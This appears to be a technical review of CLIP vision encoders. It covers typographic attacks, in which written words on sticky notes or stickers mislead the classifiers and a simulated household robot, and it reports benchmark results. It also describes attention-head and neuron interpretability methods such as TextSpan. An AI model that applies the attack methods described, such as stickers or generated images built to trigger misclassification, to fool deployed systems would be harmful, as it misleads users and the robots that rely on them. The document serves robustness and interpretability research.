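| ViT-L/14, 336-pixel images | OpenAI | 99.2% | 33.9% | 26.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 97.6% | 39.7% | 20.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 98.7% | 69.2% | 52.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | CommonPool, filtered by caption text | 98.4% | 91.8% | 85.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | WebLI | 99.2% | 81.4% | 75.5% |
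| ViT-B/32 | CommonPool, small | 74.7% | 74.3% | 74.0% |

OpenAI's original models did worst. The nine in the benchmark lost 59 points on average, and eight of them labeled more than half of the photographs with the handwritten word instead of the object. RN50x4 was right on 32.9% of the photographs, and on 35.5% and 30.5% of those in two older collections of real attack photographs.

Among models that were right on more than 90% of the clean images, the handwritten word overrode the image content in about 31% of the photographs, and the printed word did so in about 43%. In photographs where the handwritten word did this, the printed word did too about 95% of the time. Printed text is therefore a reasonable substitute for handwriting in experiments, although it somewhat exaggerates the effect.

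### What changes with size, training data and patches

Making the model larger doesn't solve the problem. Westerhoff and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between the number of parameters and the drop in accuracy. OpenAI's largest ResNet was right on 32.0% of the photographs with handwritten notes, compared with 36.6% for its ResNet-50.

Training data makes a large difference. The OpenCLIP project, an open reimplementation of CLIP, trained ten versions of ViT-B/16 on different datasets, and they scored between 68% and 92% under attack. The best used versions of CommonPool, a large collection of web images and captions, including one that kept captions related to ImageNet's classes.

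Selecting training data by CLIP score made models more vulnerable to misleading words in images. ViT-B/16 classified 88.7% of the attacked photographs correctly after training on unfiltered CommonPool, but only 71.2% after training on image-caption pairs filtered with OpenAI's ViT-L/14. For a larger model trained on a larger pool, accuracy fell by almost as much, from 74.7% to 57.6%. Westerhoff and colleagues think the new model inherits the filter's weakness, which would make sense if the filter favours images that contain the words of their captions.

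Longer training can also increase the effect. Of two ViT-g/14 models trained on LAION-2B, one was right on 69.3% of the attacked photographs after about 12 billion training examples, and the other was right on 61.9% after about 34 billion. They were equally accurate on clean photographs. This fits the idea that the encoder learns to read during training, but it is only one pair of models.

Smaller patches generally make a vision transformer more vulnerable to misleading text, possibly because they make it easier to tell letters apart on a small note. ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 are about the same size, but ViT-B/16 cuts the image into patches half as wide, which gives it four times as many. The benchmark includes both models for six training datasets, and ViT-B/16 was less accurate under attack with five of them. With OpenAI's data, accuracy was 60.8% for ViT-B/32 and 39.7% for ViT-B/16. ViT-B/16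 did better with LAION-400M, so patch size is not the only factor.

The size of the writing matters as well. Across the 99 models, accuracy fell as the sticky note took up more of the image.

### Newer encoders

SigLIP, Google's variant with a yes-or-no training loss, is more robust, but the SigLIP models trained on Google's WebLI data still lost 10 to 18 points. It's hard to say how much of the robustness comes from the training loss and how much from the data. Westerhoff and colleagues also compared CLIP and SigLIP versions of models trained on the same captions, and SigLIP scored higher, at 75.8% against 69.0%. But the smaller pair differed by only one point, so nearly all of that advantage comes from the larger pair. The benchmark doesn't include SigLIP 2.

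Research from 2026 still finds this weakness in CLIP encoders. *Dyslexify* traces it to particular attention heads in the second half of the vision transformer. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) weakened heads of this kind and improved accuracy under typographic attack by up to 46.9% (*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*).

Many chat models that accept images also use a CLIP-style encoder, but they pass its output to a language model instead of comparing it with labels. Westerhoff and colleagues showed some of these models the same photographs and asked which of the two things each one depicted. GPT-4o (2024) lost 3 points and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) lost 8. Smaller open models did much worse.

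### Do the labels cause the error?

A zero-shot classifier has to choose one of the labels it is given. Neither "Granny Smith" nor "iPod" fully describes the apple with the note, because the picture contains both an apple and the word "iPod". CLIP learned to match images with captions, and captions sometimes repeat the text in a picture. "iPod" could therefore be the best available match, and choosing it would not show that the encoder had misidentified the apple as an electronic device.

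This objection is partly right. Soon after OpenAI published the apple example, people who tried more descriptive labels reported far fewer errors. A label such as "an apple with a note reading iPod" describes both the fruit and the word, so the two no longer match different labels.

That result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the longer label also contains the word "iPod" and might win for that reason alone. A fairer test would add "a pear with a note reading iPod" to the options. If CLIP still chose the apple label, the fruit must have contributed to the score.

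There is better evidence that the encoder retains the object. The versions of LLaVA, an open chat model, that Westerhoff and colleagues tested all use OpenAI's ViT-L/14 encoder for 336-pixel images. On its own, that encoder scored the object above the handwritten word in only 33.9% of the photographs, but the largest LLaVA model got 84.9% right with the same encoder. The encoder's output therefore still contained information about the object in most cases. However, chat models of this kind usually take the vectors for all the image patches, while the CLIP score uses only the final embedding, and the object could be much clearer in the patch vectors.

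Changing the labels also has practical limits. The user has to know which word is in the picture, or write a label for every word that might be. Researchers who tried describing the added element in the prompt found that this defence worked less well for logos and other graphics than for text. Specifying that the label refers to a photograph isn't enough. Westerhoff and colleagues averaged the embeddings of 32 templates, most of them variations on "a photo of a {}", and the written words still overrode what the images showed. For chat models, adding "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks." to the question didn't help either.

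Other results are hard to explain by the labels. For each photograph, every encoder in the benchmark chose between the same two labels. ViT-B/16 was right on about 98% of the clean images both after OpenAI's training and after training on the CommonPool version filtered by caption text. On the attacked images, however, the OpenAI model was right 39.7% of the time and the CommonPool model 91.8%. The labels can make it possible for a written word to override the image, but the difference between these models must come from what they learned.

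The linear probe result rules out another version of the objection, that the word "pizza" in the picture wins because it resembles the word "pizza" in the label. The probe learned its categories from labelled photographs and never compared an image with a sentence, yet it classified 95.4% of the images as waste containers when "trash" was written on them. It still had to choose from a fixed list, so this result doesn't address the complaint about missing options.

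In Iranmanesh and Liu's experiment, a written word had to push a CLIP score past a fixed threshold, not only beat a poor set of alternatives. They simulated a household robot that looks for an object, picks it up and delivers it, and they placed stickers with the object's name in the rooms. CLIP scores each detected item against the name of the object the robot is looking for. If the score is high enough, the software replaces the item's original label, stores the new one in the robot's map and can send the robot to fetch the wrong thing. The attack succeeded in 40 of 59 test runs (67.8%).

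That success rate is weak evidence about household robots in general. The researchers chose the 59 runs from 1,199 because they could clearly attribute a failure in those runs to the stickers. They also added the CLIP step themselves, because the robot's original object detector doesn't respond to written words.

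## How can the image-text score be split among attention heads and described in words?

The photographs with sticky notes suggest that CLIP's encoder detects both an object and the word written beside it, but the final score doesn't show how much each contributed. Gandelsman and colleagues split the score into parts, each from one attention head and one patch of the image. They also wrote an algorithm, TextSpan, that describes in ordinary sentences what a head contributes. Their method is for vision transformers, and most of their results come from ViT-L-14, a model with 24 layers of 16 heads that the OpenCLIP project trained on LAION-2B.

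### Writing the embedding as a sum

Because each layer of a vision transformer adds its result to the class token, the token's final state is its starting value plus everything the attention layers and MLPs added along the way. The projection P is linear, so projecting the total gives the same result as projecting each part and then adding:

$$M_{\text{image}}(I) = P[Z^0]_{\text{cls}} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} P\big[\mathrm{MSA}^l(Z^{l-1})\big]_{\text{cls}} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} P\big[\mathrm{MLP}^l(\hat Z^l)\big]_{\text{cls}}$$

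The subscript "cls" means that only the class token's values count. Each term is one component's direct effect, which is what that component adds straight to the embedding. The term excludes any effect the component has by changing the input to later layers.

The attention terms split further, because each head's output is a weighted sum over the tokens. For head h in layer l and token i, the contribution to the embedding is

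$$c_{i,l,h} = P\,\alpha_i^{l,h}\, W_{VO}^{l,h}\, z_i^{l-1}$$

where α is the attention weight, W is the head's matrix and z is the token's vector when it enters the layer. ViT-L-14 has 384 heads and 257 tokens (256 patches and the class token), so its attention layers contribute 98,688 of these vectors. Each one has as many dimensions as the embedding and lies in the space CLIP shares with text, so one can compare it with a sentence.

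The score then splits in the same way. If t̂ is the text embedding scaled to length one, and r(t) collects what the MLPs and the class token's starting value add,

$$s(I,t) = \frac{1}{\lVert M_{\text{image}}(I)\rVert}\Big(\sum_{i,l,h}\langle c_{i,l,h},\, \hat t\,\rangle + r(t)\Big)$$

Dividing by the embedding's length scales every text's score equally, so it can't change which text scores highest. Adding the dot products over patches gives each head's share of the score, and adding them over heads gives each patch's share. A share is negative when the head or patch lowers the text's score.

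One complication is layer normalisation, a step that rescales the class token just before the projection. It subtracts the mean μ of the token's values, divides by their standard deviation σ, and applies two learned vectors γ and β:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \left[\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}\right] * x \;-\; \left[\frac{\mu\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} - \beta\right]$$

The star means multiplication entry by entry, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Dividing by σ would normally make the parts' contributions inseparable, because σ depends on all the parts together. Gandelsman and colleagues therefore run the image through the model, record μ and σ, and treat them as constants. They make the first bracket part of P and divide the second equally among the c terms. Each layer also normalises its input, but this only changes what a head receives, and the head's output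 is still added to the same sum.

For a given image, the parts add up exactly to the score. But any total can be written as a sum of parts, and nothing so far shows that these parts mean anything.

### Which parts of the sum matter

Gandelsman and colleagues used mean-ablation to find out which components the embedding depends on. They replaced a component's direct effect with its average over ImageNet's validation images and measured how far zero-shot accuracy fell. The average is the same for every image, so it can't help tell a dog from a bicycle, but it keeps the embedding roughly where it would normally be. Setting the component to zero would remove that constant part too.

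When they replaced the direct effects of all the MLPs at once, ViT-L-14's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 75.25% to 74.12%. ViT-B-16 lost about three points and ViT-H-14 less than two. They then replaced the attention layers, starting from the first, and accuracy hardly changed until the last four layers, when it fell sharply. In ViT-L-14, most of the direct effect therefore comes from the 64 heads in those four layers.

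The first 20 layers still affect the score, because the late heads can only pass on information that earlier layers have put in the tokens. An MLP neuron with almost no direct effect can still change the score through the heads that read its output. Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores these indirect effects. It can show which head passed on the information that an image contains an apple, but not where in the network the model recognised the apple.

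### How TextSpan describes a head

A head produces a different vector for each image. TextSpan looks for a small set of sentences whose directions account for most of the variation among these vectors. This resembles principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, except that each direction must be the direction of a sentence. No formula gives the best set, so the algorithm picks sentences one at a time.

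It starts with the head's outputs for many images and the embeddings of a pool of candidate sentences, which it first projects onto the space the head's outputs occupy. Each round then has three steps:

1. Compute the dot product of every sentence with every head output, and choose the sentence whose dot products vary most across images.
2. Subtract that sentence's direction from all the head outputs.
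3. Subtract it from all the remaining sentences too, and start the next round with what is left.

An invented head with two dimensions shows why the subtraction matters. Suppose its outputs for four images are (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1), and the pool contains "red" at (1, 0), "scarlet" at (0.8, 0.6) and "striped" at (0, 1). The variances are 9 for "red", 6.12 for "scarlet" and 1 for "striped", so TextSpan chooses "red" first. A plain ranking would put "scarlet" second, although it mostly repeats "red". Subtracting the "red" direction leaves outputs of (0, 1) and (0, −1), twice each, and reduces "scarlet" to (0, 0.6). The variance for "scarlet" falls to 0.36 while "striped" stays at 1, so TextSpan chooses "striped" next.

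The example also shows that a description low on the list may look out of place even when it captures something real. From the second round on, the method picks each sentence for the part of its meaning that earlier sentences didn't cover, but the list shows the whole sentence.

Gandelsman and colleagues built the pool by having ChatGPT write short, general image descriptions, then asking for more of certain kinds they had noticed, such as colours and letters. This produced 3,498 sentences. To test the result, they replaced the output of each of the 64 late heads with its projection onto 60 chosen sentences and mean-ablated everything else. ImageNet accuracy was still 72.77%.

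That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the matrix of each head in ViT-L-14 has rank 64. Apart from normalisation, a head's output can vary in only 64 independent directions, and almost any 60 of them would cover most of it. The comparison between pools is more informative. The ChatGPT sentences gave higher accuracy than common English words or random vectors at every number of descriptions tested, from 10 to 60 per head.

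### Heads for places, colours and letters

In the names below, L22.H11 means head 11 of layer 22. Numbering starts at zero, so layer 23 is the last.

| Head | Apparent role | Two of its top five descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| L21.H11 | location | "Photo captured in the Arizona desert", "Picture taken in Cyprus" |
| L23.H10 | counting | "Image with six subjects", "An image of the number 3" |
| L22.H11 | colour | "A charcoal gray color", "Image with a red color" |
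| L22.H1 | shape | "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" |
| L22.H8 | letters | "A photo with the letter V", "A photo with the letter F" |
| L22.H7 | seasons | "Serene winter wonderland", "Crisp autumn leaves" |
| L21.H6 | unclear | "Photo taken in the Italian pizzerias", "thrilling motorsport race" |

Gandelsman and colleagues checked such labels by searching for images. When they ranked images by how closely one head's output matched its top description, the best matches generally fitted the description. They also searched for images similar to a starting image, using one head's output at a time. For the same starting image, the search with a colour head returned other black-and-white objects, while the search with a counting head returned other images with two objects.

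A head's label names the property its output varies with, but the head may not measure that property well. For example, zero-shot CLIP counts poorly even though ViT-L-14 has a counting head. That head's descriptions mix quantities ("Image with four people") with numerals ("An image of the number 10"), so pictures of three apples and of the digit 3 might affect it similarly.

Several heads can also share a role. Most of the top five descriptions are colours for L21.H0, L21.H9, L22.H10 and L22.H11, and places for at least three heads. Removing one colour head would leave others that carry colour.

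### The apple, head by head

With the score split up, one can work out why an apple with an "iPod" note gets the wrong label. The numbers here are invented, and each is a share of the final CLIP score:

| Part of the model | "apple" | "iPod" |
|---|---|---|
| Object head | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Letter head | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Everything else | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Total | 0.26 | 0.32 |

"iPod" wins by 0.06, although the object head adds much more to the score for "apple". Suppose that the letter head's average contribution over many ordinary images is 0.02 for each text. Mean-ablation replaces its contributions of 0.01 to "apple" and 0.22 to "iPod" with this average. The totals become 0.27 for "apple" and 0.12 for "iPod", so "apple" wins by 0.15. At a temperature of 0.01, the classifier would give "iPod" a probability of 99.8% before the ablation and "apple" more than 99.99% after it.

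The ablated model also loses whatever the letter head could contribute about a shop sign or a book cover, where the writing is part of the image's content. Experiments that suppress heads in attacked images can test whether real heads behave this neatly.

The same table could describe a generated picture. If someone optimises an image to score highly for "apple", adding to the object head's contribution raises the total as much as adding the same amount to the letter head's. Drawing an apple or writing "apple" on a wall can therefore both raise the score, and the total alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

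### Removing the background from a bird classifier

Gandelsman and colleagues tested their labels on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto unrelated backgrounds. Models must tell waterbirds from landbirds, but they tend to rely on the scenery and make mistakes when a landbird appears in front of water. The researchers used the TextSpan lists to pick out by hand all the heads related to geography or type of place, then mean-ablated those heads' direct effects.

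| Group (ViT-L-14) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 93.1% | 92.1% |
| Waterbird on land | 66.2% | 77.8% |
| Landbird on water | 47.7% | 72.9% |
| Landbird on land | 94.8% | 94.9% |

Accuracy in the worst group rose from 48% to 73%, with almost no loss elsewhere and no retraining. This is good evidence for the location labels, because the two groups that improved were the ones with misleading backgrounds.

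As a control, the team ablated ten random heads instead. The best of five random draws reached 57.7% accuracy in the worst group, so part of the gain may have little to do with location. But this comparison favors the random heads, because it uses only the best draw and some of those heads could have carried background information.

The repair worked less well in the other two models. In ViT-B-16, accuracy for the worst group rose from 45.6% to 57.5%, compared with 52.3% for the best random draw. In ViT-H-14, it rose only from 37.2% to 43.3%, and accuracy for waterbirds on water dropped from 69.8% to 62.3%. The repair also depended on people knowing beforehand that the background was the problem, which someone judging a new image generator may not know.

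### Which part of the picture raised the score

Adding up the contributions by patch instead of by head produces a heatmap of which patches raise the score for a given text. Each patch's value is the dot product of its total contribution with the embedding of a text such as "An image of a dog". Gandelsman and colleagues subtracted the average heatmap over all the ImageNet class descriptions, to remove what every text has in common, and marked the patches above a threshold as the object.

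They compared these outlines with hand-drawn ones on 4,276 ImageNet pictures. The method labelled 75.2% of pixels correctly as object or background, against 70.3% for the best of the six earlier explanation methods they tested. On a stricter measure, which divides the overlap between the predicted and true regions by their combined area, it scored 54.5%, against 47.5% for the best earlier method.

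The outlines suggest that information about an object mostly stays near the object. This wasn't guaranteed, because by layer 20 each patch's token has exchanged information with all the others many times, and the token for a dog's ear could hold information about the sofa behind it. A quarter of the pixels are wrong, so a bright patch is only a hint about what raised the score, and someone should still look at the picture.

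Splitting the score by both head and patch gives finer heatmaps. For one photograph, the strongest description for location head L22.H13 was "Photo taken in Paris, France", and the patches that contributed to it were the ones showing the Eiffel Tower.

### How many heads have a single role

Gandelsman and colleagues say that many heads have no clear role. They suggest that some heads may not track any coherent property, that the pool of sentences may lack the right descriptions, or that some heads may only make sense when considered together.

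Two later studies looked at the last four layers of the same six models and counted the heads that have a clear role. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (Madasu, Lal and colleagues, 2024) used ChatGPT to give each head a one-word label based on its TextSpan descriptions, then checked by hand how many descriptions fitted the label. *Pruning the Paradox* (Madasu, Lal and Howard, 2025) also took labels from ChatGPT, but used three language models to check the descriptions and counted a description only if all three agreed.

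| Model | Training data | At least 3 fit (2024) | At least 3 of 5 fit (2025) | All 5 fit (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 44% | 75% | 17% |
| ViT-B/32 | DataComp | 15% | 63% | 23% |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 35% | 79% | 21% |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 17% | 77% | 27% |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 45% | 66% | 25% |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 56% | 84% | 33% |

The two middle columns use nearly the same threshold for the same models, but their results differ widely. For the DataComp model, the share is 15% in one column and 63% in the other. Broad labels may explain more of this gap than lenient judging. The 2025 list of fully consistent heads includes some labelled "Descriptive", "Visual" and "Subjects", which seem to fit almost any image description. Lenient judging is probably not the whole explanation, since one of the researchers checked 100 descriptions in each of three models and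 mostly agreed with the language models that judged them.

Both studies agree on ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B, which comes first in every column. Gandelsman and colleagues used this model for their table of labelled heads, so that table shows a favourable case. Even there, all five descriptions match the label for only a third of the late heads. For L21.H6, which ChatGPT labelled "Professions", at most one of the five descriptions fits.

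Heads in the larger models also share labels less often. The 2024 study measured this with an entanglement score, which is zero if no two heads have the same label. The two ViT-L/14 models scored about 0.35, and the four smaller ones between 0.44 and 0.54.

This approach suits CLIP's ResNet encoders less well because they use attention only in their final pooling layer. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) argues that, with so few heads, each must represent several concepts. It therefore splits the embedding into contributions from pairs of one neuron and one head.

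### Switching labelled heads off

A head can have a clear label and still have little effect on the model's output. Madasu and colleagues (2025) tested this by setting the attention weights of chosen heads to zero while the model was running. This also changes the input to later layers, so the test includes the heads' indirect effects, unlike the Waterbirds repair.

Switching off the fully consistent heads in OpenAI's ViT-B/16 lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, from 68.2% to 51.7%. Switching off the least consistent heads lowered it only to 65.4%, but there are fewer of those. Switching off randomly chosen other heads, equal in number to the fully consistent ones, is a fairer comparison, and it also lowered accuracy much less.

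This pattern doesn't always hold. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 lost less than three points on CIFAR-100 whichever group of heads was switched off. In ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-2B, the least consistent heads mattered more on CIFAR-10 than the most consistent ones, even though there were fewer of them. So although a clear label makes a head easier to discuss, it isn't a reliable sign that the model depends on that head.

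The best test of the labels themselves used Country-211, in which a model has to name the country where a photograph was taken. Switching off the location heads in OpenAI's ViT-B/16 reduced accuracy from 22.8% to 14.1%, while switching off heads for unrelated concepts such as animals had little effect. This drop on a task that depends on location supports the Waterbirds result, where removing location heads helped because the location was misleading.

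Madasu and colleagues also searched FairFace, a collection of portraits balanced by race, for 104 occupations and measured how far the top results over-represented any group. Switching off the consistent heads reduced the racial skew in OpenAI's ViT-B/16 from 64.6 to 55.6. They call the reduction consistent across models, but in OpenAI's ViT-L/14 the skew rose slightly. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) applies the additive decomposition to all 384 heads of ViT-L/14 to investigate whether bias sits in particular heads.

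Heads also specialise in models that generate text. In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) used a similar greedy algorithm on the language model Mistral-7B, with the model's own vocabulary in place of a pool of sentences. They found heads for months, nationalities, numbers and politics. They then reversed the sign of the output of the eight heads most closely tied to country names, 0.8% of the total. The model got noticeably worse at quiz questions whose answer is a country, and its performance on other questions fell less. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads made no significant difference.

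### Looking inside a head

A head with a mixed list of descriptions may have several separate roles. In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) therefore look for roles within heads. They also object that TextSpan's labels depend on the images run through the model, so they work from the weights instead.

One method applies singular value decomposition to an attention head's matrix W, which splits it into 64 operations. Each operation detects one direction in the incoming tokens and writes one direction into the class token, with a given strength. To name an output direction, the method expresses it as a sum of a few concepts from ConceptNet, a large public database of everyday terms. A greedy algorithm picks the concepts, favouring those that both account for the part of the direction not yet explained and resemble the concepts already chosen. The second criterion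 makes the lists easier to read, but they may look more coherent than the directions are.

These results are a rare independent check on TextSpan, because they concern the same model but use a different pool of text and no head outputs. For the strongest direction in L22.H7, the seasons head, Gentile and colleagues get "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter". For one direction in the location head L21.H11, they get "ocean beach", "surf culture" and "catalina island". TextSpan's top description for L20.H4 is "Image with a pair of subjects", and they get "two girls" and "comedy duos" for the strongest direction in that head. The researchers chose which examples to print, and both methods use the same text encoder to label directions. Still, the agreement makes it less likely that the labels are artifacts of the ChatGPT sentences or the ImageNet images.

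Removing individual directions has so far worked only slightly better than removing whole heads. Gentile and colleagues had a language model rate how much each of the 4,096 directions in the last four layers concerned backgrounds, then set the strength of the background-related ones to zero. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 47.9% to 70.6%. When they repeated the removal of whole heads chosen with TextSpan, using zeros instead of averages, accuracy reached 68.0%. Removing random directions lowered accuracy slightly.

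The same approach barely helped on a task closer to content filtering. The task was to search a mixed collection with unsafe captions and retrieve the safe counterpart of each unsafe image. Removing the directions related to violence, nudity and other unsafe subjects raised the rate at which the safe counterpart appeared in the top ten results from 29.3% to 29.5%. With unsafe images as queries and captions as results, the rate rose from 38.9% to 40.4%. Safe-CLIP, a version of CLIP trained for this purpose, reached 46.3% and 62.3%. Finding directions with the right names was not enough to control what the model retrieved, perhaps because unsafe content is spread over many more directions than scenery is, or because the language model picked the wrong ones.

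Gentile and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP on pictures of flowers, pets and birds, and found that the heads' output directions barely changed. Other researchers fine-tuned CLIP on human preferences to make the image-scoring models HPS and PickScore. If that training changed the directions as little, these models probably still have CLIP's original location, colour and letter heads, with somewhat different weights. But learning which of two pictures people prefer is a different task from naming flowers, so this would need checking in HPS and PickScore.

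## What do neurons contribute once their effect is followed through later attention layers?

The neurons in a vision transformer's MLPs add almost nothing directly to the embedding, as Gandelsman and colleagues found when they replaced the MLPs' direct effects with their averages. But these neurons also write into the image patch tokens, and later attention heads pass some of that content to the class token. A neuron that detects snow in one corner of a picture affects the embedding by this route.

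In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) measured what a neuron adds to the embedding through later attention heads. They call this the neuron's second-order effect.

### From a neuron to the embedding

Neuron n in layer l has an activation p on each token i. The MLP multiplies this activation by a fixed vector w and adds the result to the token. Each head h in a later layer l′ then gives the token an attention weight a and multiplies it by the head's matrix W. Adding up over all later heads and all tokens, and projecting with P, gives the second-order effect:

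$$\phi_n^l(I)=\sum_{l'=l+1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Big(\sum_{i=0}^{K}p_i^{l,n}(I)\,a_i^{l',h}(I)\Big)\,P\,W_{VO}^{l',h}\,w^{l,n}$$

Everything after the bracket depends only on the model's weights, so each later head has one fixed vector for this neuron. The bracket is a single number that says how much of that vector the image adds. (The full version also accounts for layer normalisation, as the decomposition into heads does.)

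Suppose a neuron has activations of 4 on one patch and 1 on another. One later head gives these patches attention weights of 0.3 and 0.1, so the weighted sum of the activations is 4 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.1 = 1.3. A second head uses weights of 0.05 and 0.5, which gives 0.7. If the heads' fixed vectors are (2, 0) and (1, 1) respectively, the neuron adds 1.3 × (2, 0) + 0.7 × (1, 1) = (3.3, 0.7) to the embedding.

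A neuron can therefore be very active on a patch and still add almost nothing, if no later head attends to that patch. Labels based on the images that activate a neuron most don't account for this. *MICLIP* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) criticizes such labels more broadly, arguing that a large activation needn't mean the concept is present and that even a negative activation can support a prediction.

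### What the model loses without its neurons

Most of the experiments used OpenAI's ViT-B/32, which has twelve layers, numbered 0 to 11. Gandelsman and colleagues mean-ablated the second-order effects of all the neurons in one layer at a time. ImageNet accuracy fell most for layers 8 to 10, whose output feeds the heads that produce most of the embedding. Ablating layer 9's effects cut accuracy from about 63% to 29.6%. In the larger ViT-L/14, no single layer caused as large a drop, and the effects were spread over more layers.

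They also replaced the activations of layer 9's neurons with averages while the model was running, which removes the neurons' influence by every route. Accuracy was 52.3%, much higher than when they removed only the second-order effects, even though removing all of the influence should do more damage.

Gandelsman and colleagues attribute the difference to self-repair, an idea from research on language models in which other parts of a network make up for a missing one. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found that when they knocked out one attention layer, another increased its effect. In the middle layers, this and weaker opposition from MLPs restored about 70% of what the model had lost. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), also about language models, disputes part of this explanation, arguing that the components that seem to respond to a deletion already opposed the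 deleted component in the intact model.

Whichever account is right for CLIP, the two figures measure different things. Ablating second-order effects edits the finished embedding, after every layer has run, so the rest of the model cannot adjust. The 29.6% therefore shows how much of the normal embedding depends on those effects, while the 52.3% is the better guide to what would happen if someone switched the neurons off in a working filter.

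### A few images and one direction

Each neuron has a large second-order effect on fewer than 2% of images. Replacing each neuron's effect with its average on all the other images barely changed accuracy, but doing so only on the 100 images where the effect was largest lowered accuracy considerably.

The effect also lies close to one direction in the embedding space. This isn't guaranteed, because the output of a neuron in layer 9 passes through 24 later heads, each with its own fixed vector, and the mixture of these vectors changes from image to image. For each neuron, Gandelsman and colleagues took the images on which it had the largest effects and computed r, the direction along which those effects vary most. They then replaced the effect of every neuron in a layer, on every image, with a multiple of that neuron's r plus a constant, and lost almost no accuracy.

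But a single direction only approximates a neuron's second-order effects. In layer 9, the main direction explains 48.2% of their variance. ImageNet classification apparently works without the rest, perhaps because errors from thousands of neurons partly cancel when the model adds them up. A task that depends on finer distinctions might need it.

Because r is in the space that images share with text, the researchers could rewrite it as a weighted sum of a few text embeddings:

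$$r_n^l \approx \sum_{j}\gamma_j\, M_{\text{text}}(t_j)$$

They chose the texts with orthogonal matching pursuit, a greedy algorithm that picks the text closest to the part of r not yet explained, recalculates all the weights γ, and repeats. This method only has to describe a single vector, whereas TextSpan has to cover the variation among many outputs of a head. A weight can be negative, which means the neuron pushes the embedding away from that text.

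With the 30,000 most common English words as the pool, the top four words for some neurons in layer 9 were:

| Neuron | Top four words |
|---|---|
| 4 | snowy, frost, closings, advent |
| 391 | woodworking, swelling (negative), cedar, heirloom |
| 2137 | refreshments, gelatin, sour, cosmopolitan |
| 2914 | motorhome, yacht, cirrus, cabriolet |

The list for neuron 4 makes sense if "closings" refers to schools that close in heavy snow. Neuron 2914 combines road vehicles with boats, and the images on which it has the largest effect include both. Gandelsman and colleagues describe neurons like this as typical but don't count them.

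The four words listed for a neuron are useful hints, but they are only a small part of its description and don't define what it does. Accuracy approached its original level when the researchers used 128 texts per neuron, and the embedding has only 512 dimensions, so 128 well-chosen texts could reproduce a good part of almost any vector. The 50 images with the largest effects also contained subjects missing from the first four descriptions.

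The same word lists can describe a picture. In a handful of examples, between 29 and 59 neurons in layer 9 had an unusually large effect on each image, and their combined words matched its objects and setting. The top word came from only one or two neurons each time. This is a little surprising, because the researchers say many neurons encode the same concept. The other neurons may have had synonyms in their lists.

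### Finding objects and misleading the classifier

Gandelsman and colleagues tested whether the directions are useful by outlining objects with them. For a class name such as "dog", they picked the 200 neurons in layers 8 to 10 whose directions had the largest absolute dot products with the name's embedding. They averaged these neurons' activations on each patch to make a heatmap, then marked the patches above a threshold as the object. This labelled 78.1% of pixels correctly, against 76.5% for the earlier heatmaps based on direct effects. The gain is small, but the new heatmaps cover more of the object, while the earlier ones tend to pick out its most distinctive parts.

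If unrelated things share a neuron, one of them should be able to raise CLIP's score for the other. The researchers tested this with pairs of classes from CIFAR-10. They used the word lists to find things that share neurons with the wrong class, then had an image generator draw the right class together with those things. They removed any picture that showed the wrong class, then had CLIP choose between the two labels for the remaining pictures.

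CLIP misclassified about 23% of the dog pictures as deer. For the other four pairs, such as ships mistaken for trucks, the rate was 5% to 8%. Pictures based on randomly chosen neurons fooled it at most about 1% of the time. Choosing words only because their embeddings resembled the wrong class worked up to 5% of the time. For birds mistaken for frogs, the difference between this simpler method (5%) and the neuron method (8%) is within the variation between repeated runs, so the dog result is the strongest evidence.

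Most of the pictures didn't fool CLIP, and a choice between two labels is easier to change than a choice from a longer list. But the ones that did fool it worked without misleading words or hidden changes to the pixels. In the examples with heatmaps, the added objects contributed most to the wrong label. An image generator searching for a higher score could add the same kind of objects, even if nobody intended it.

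### Neuron-head pairs in CLIP's ResNets

CLIP's ResNet encoders need a different treatment. After each addition they set negative values to zero, so the contributions of early layers don't simply add up in the output. The last convolutional layer is an exception, because only attention pooling follows it. In *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025), Bu and Gandelsman split the embedding into one contribution for every combination of a neuron in that layer and a head in the pooling layer:

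$$M_{\text{image}}(I)=\sum_{n=1}^{C}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Big(\sum_{i=0}^{K}a_i^{h}(I)\,z_{i,n}(I)\Big)\,w^{n,h}$$

Here z is the neuron's activation at position i, a is the head's attention to that position, and w is the neuron's row in the head's matrix. RN50x16, the main model in the study, has 3,072 such neurons and 48 heads, or about 147,000 neuron-head pairs.

The formula explains why a pair is easier to label than a neuron. Each pair has one fixed vector w, and the image only determines how much of it to add. Replacing every pair's contribution with a single direction left ImageNet accuracy unchanged at 70.7%. This follows from the algebra, although Bu and Gandelsman present it as a finding. A neuron's total contribution mixes 48 different vectors in changing proportions, so one direction can't capture it fully. With one direction per neuron, accuracy fell to 66.9%, and with four it was 70.0%.

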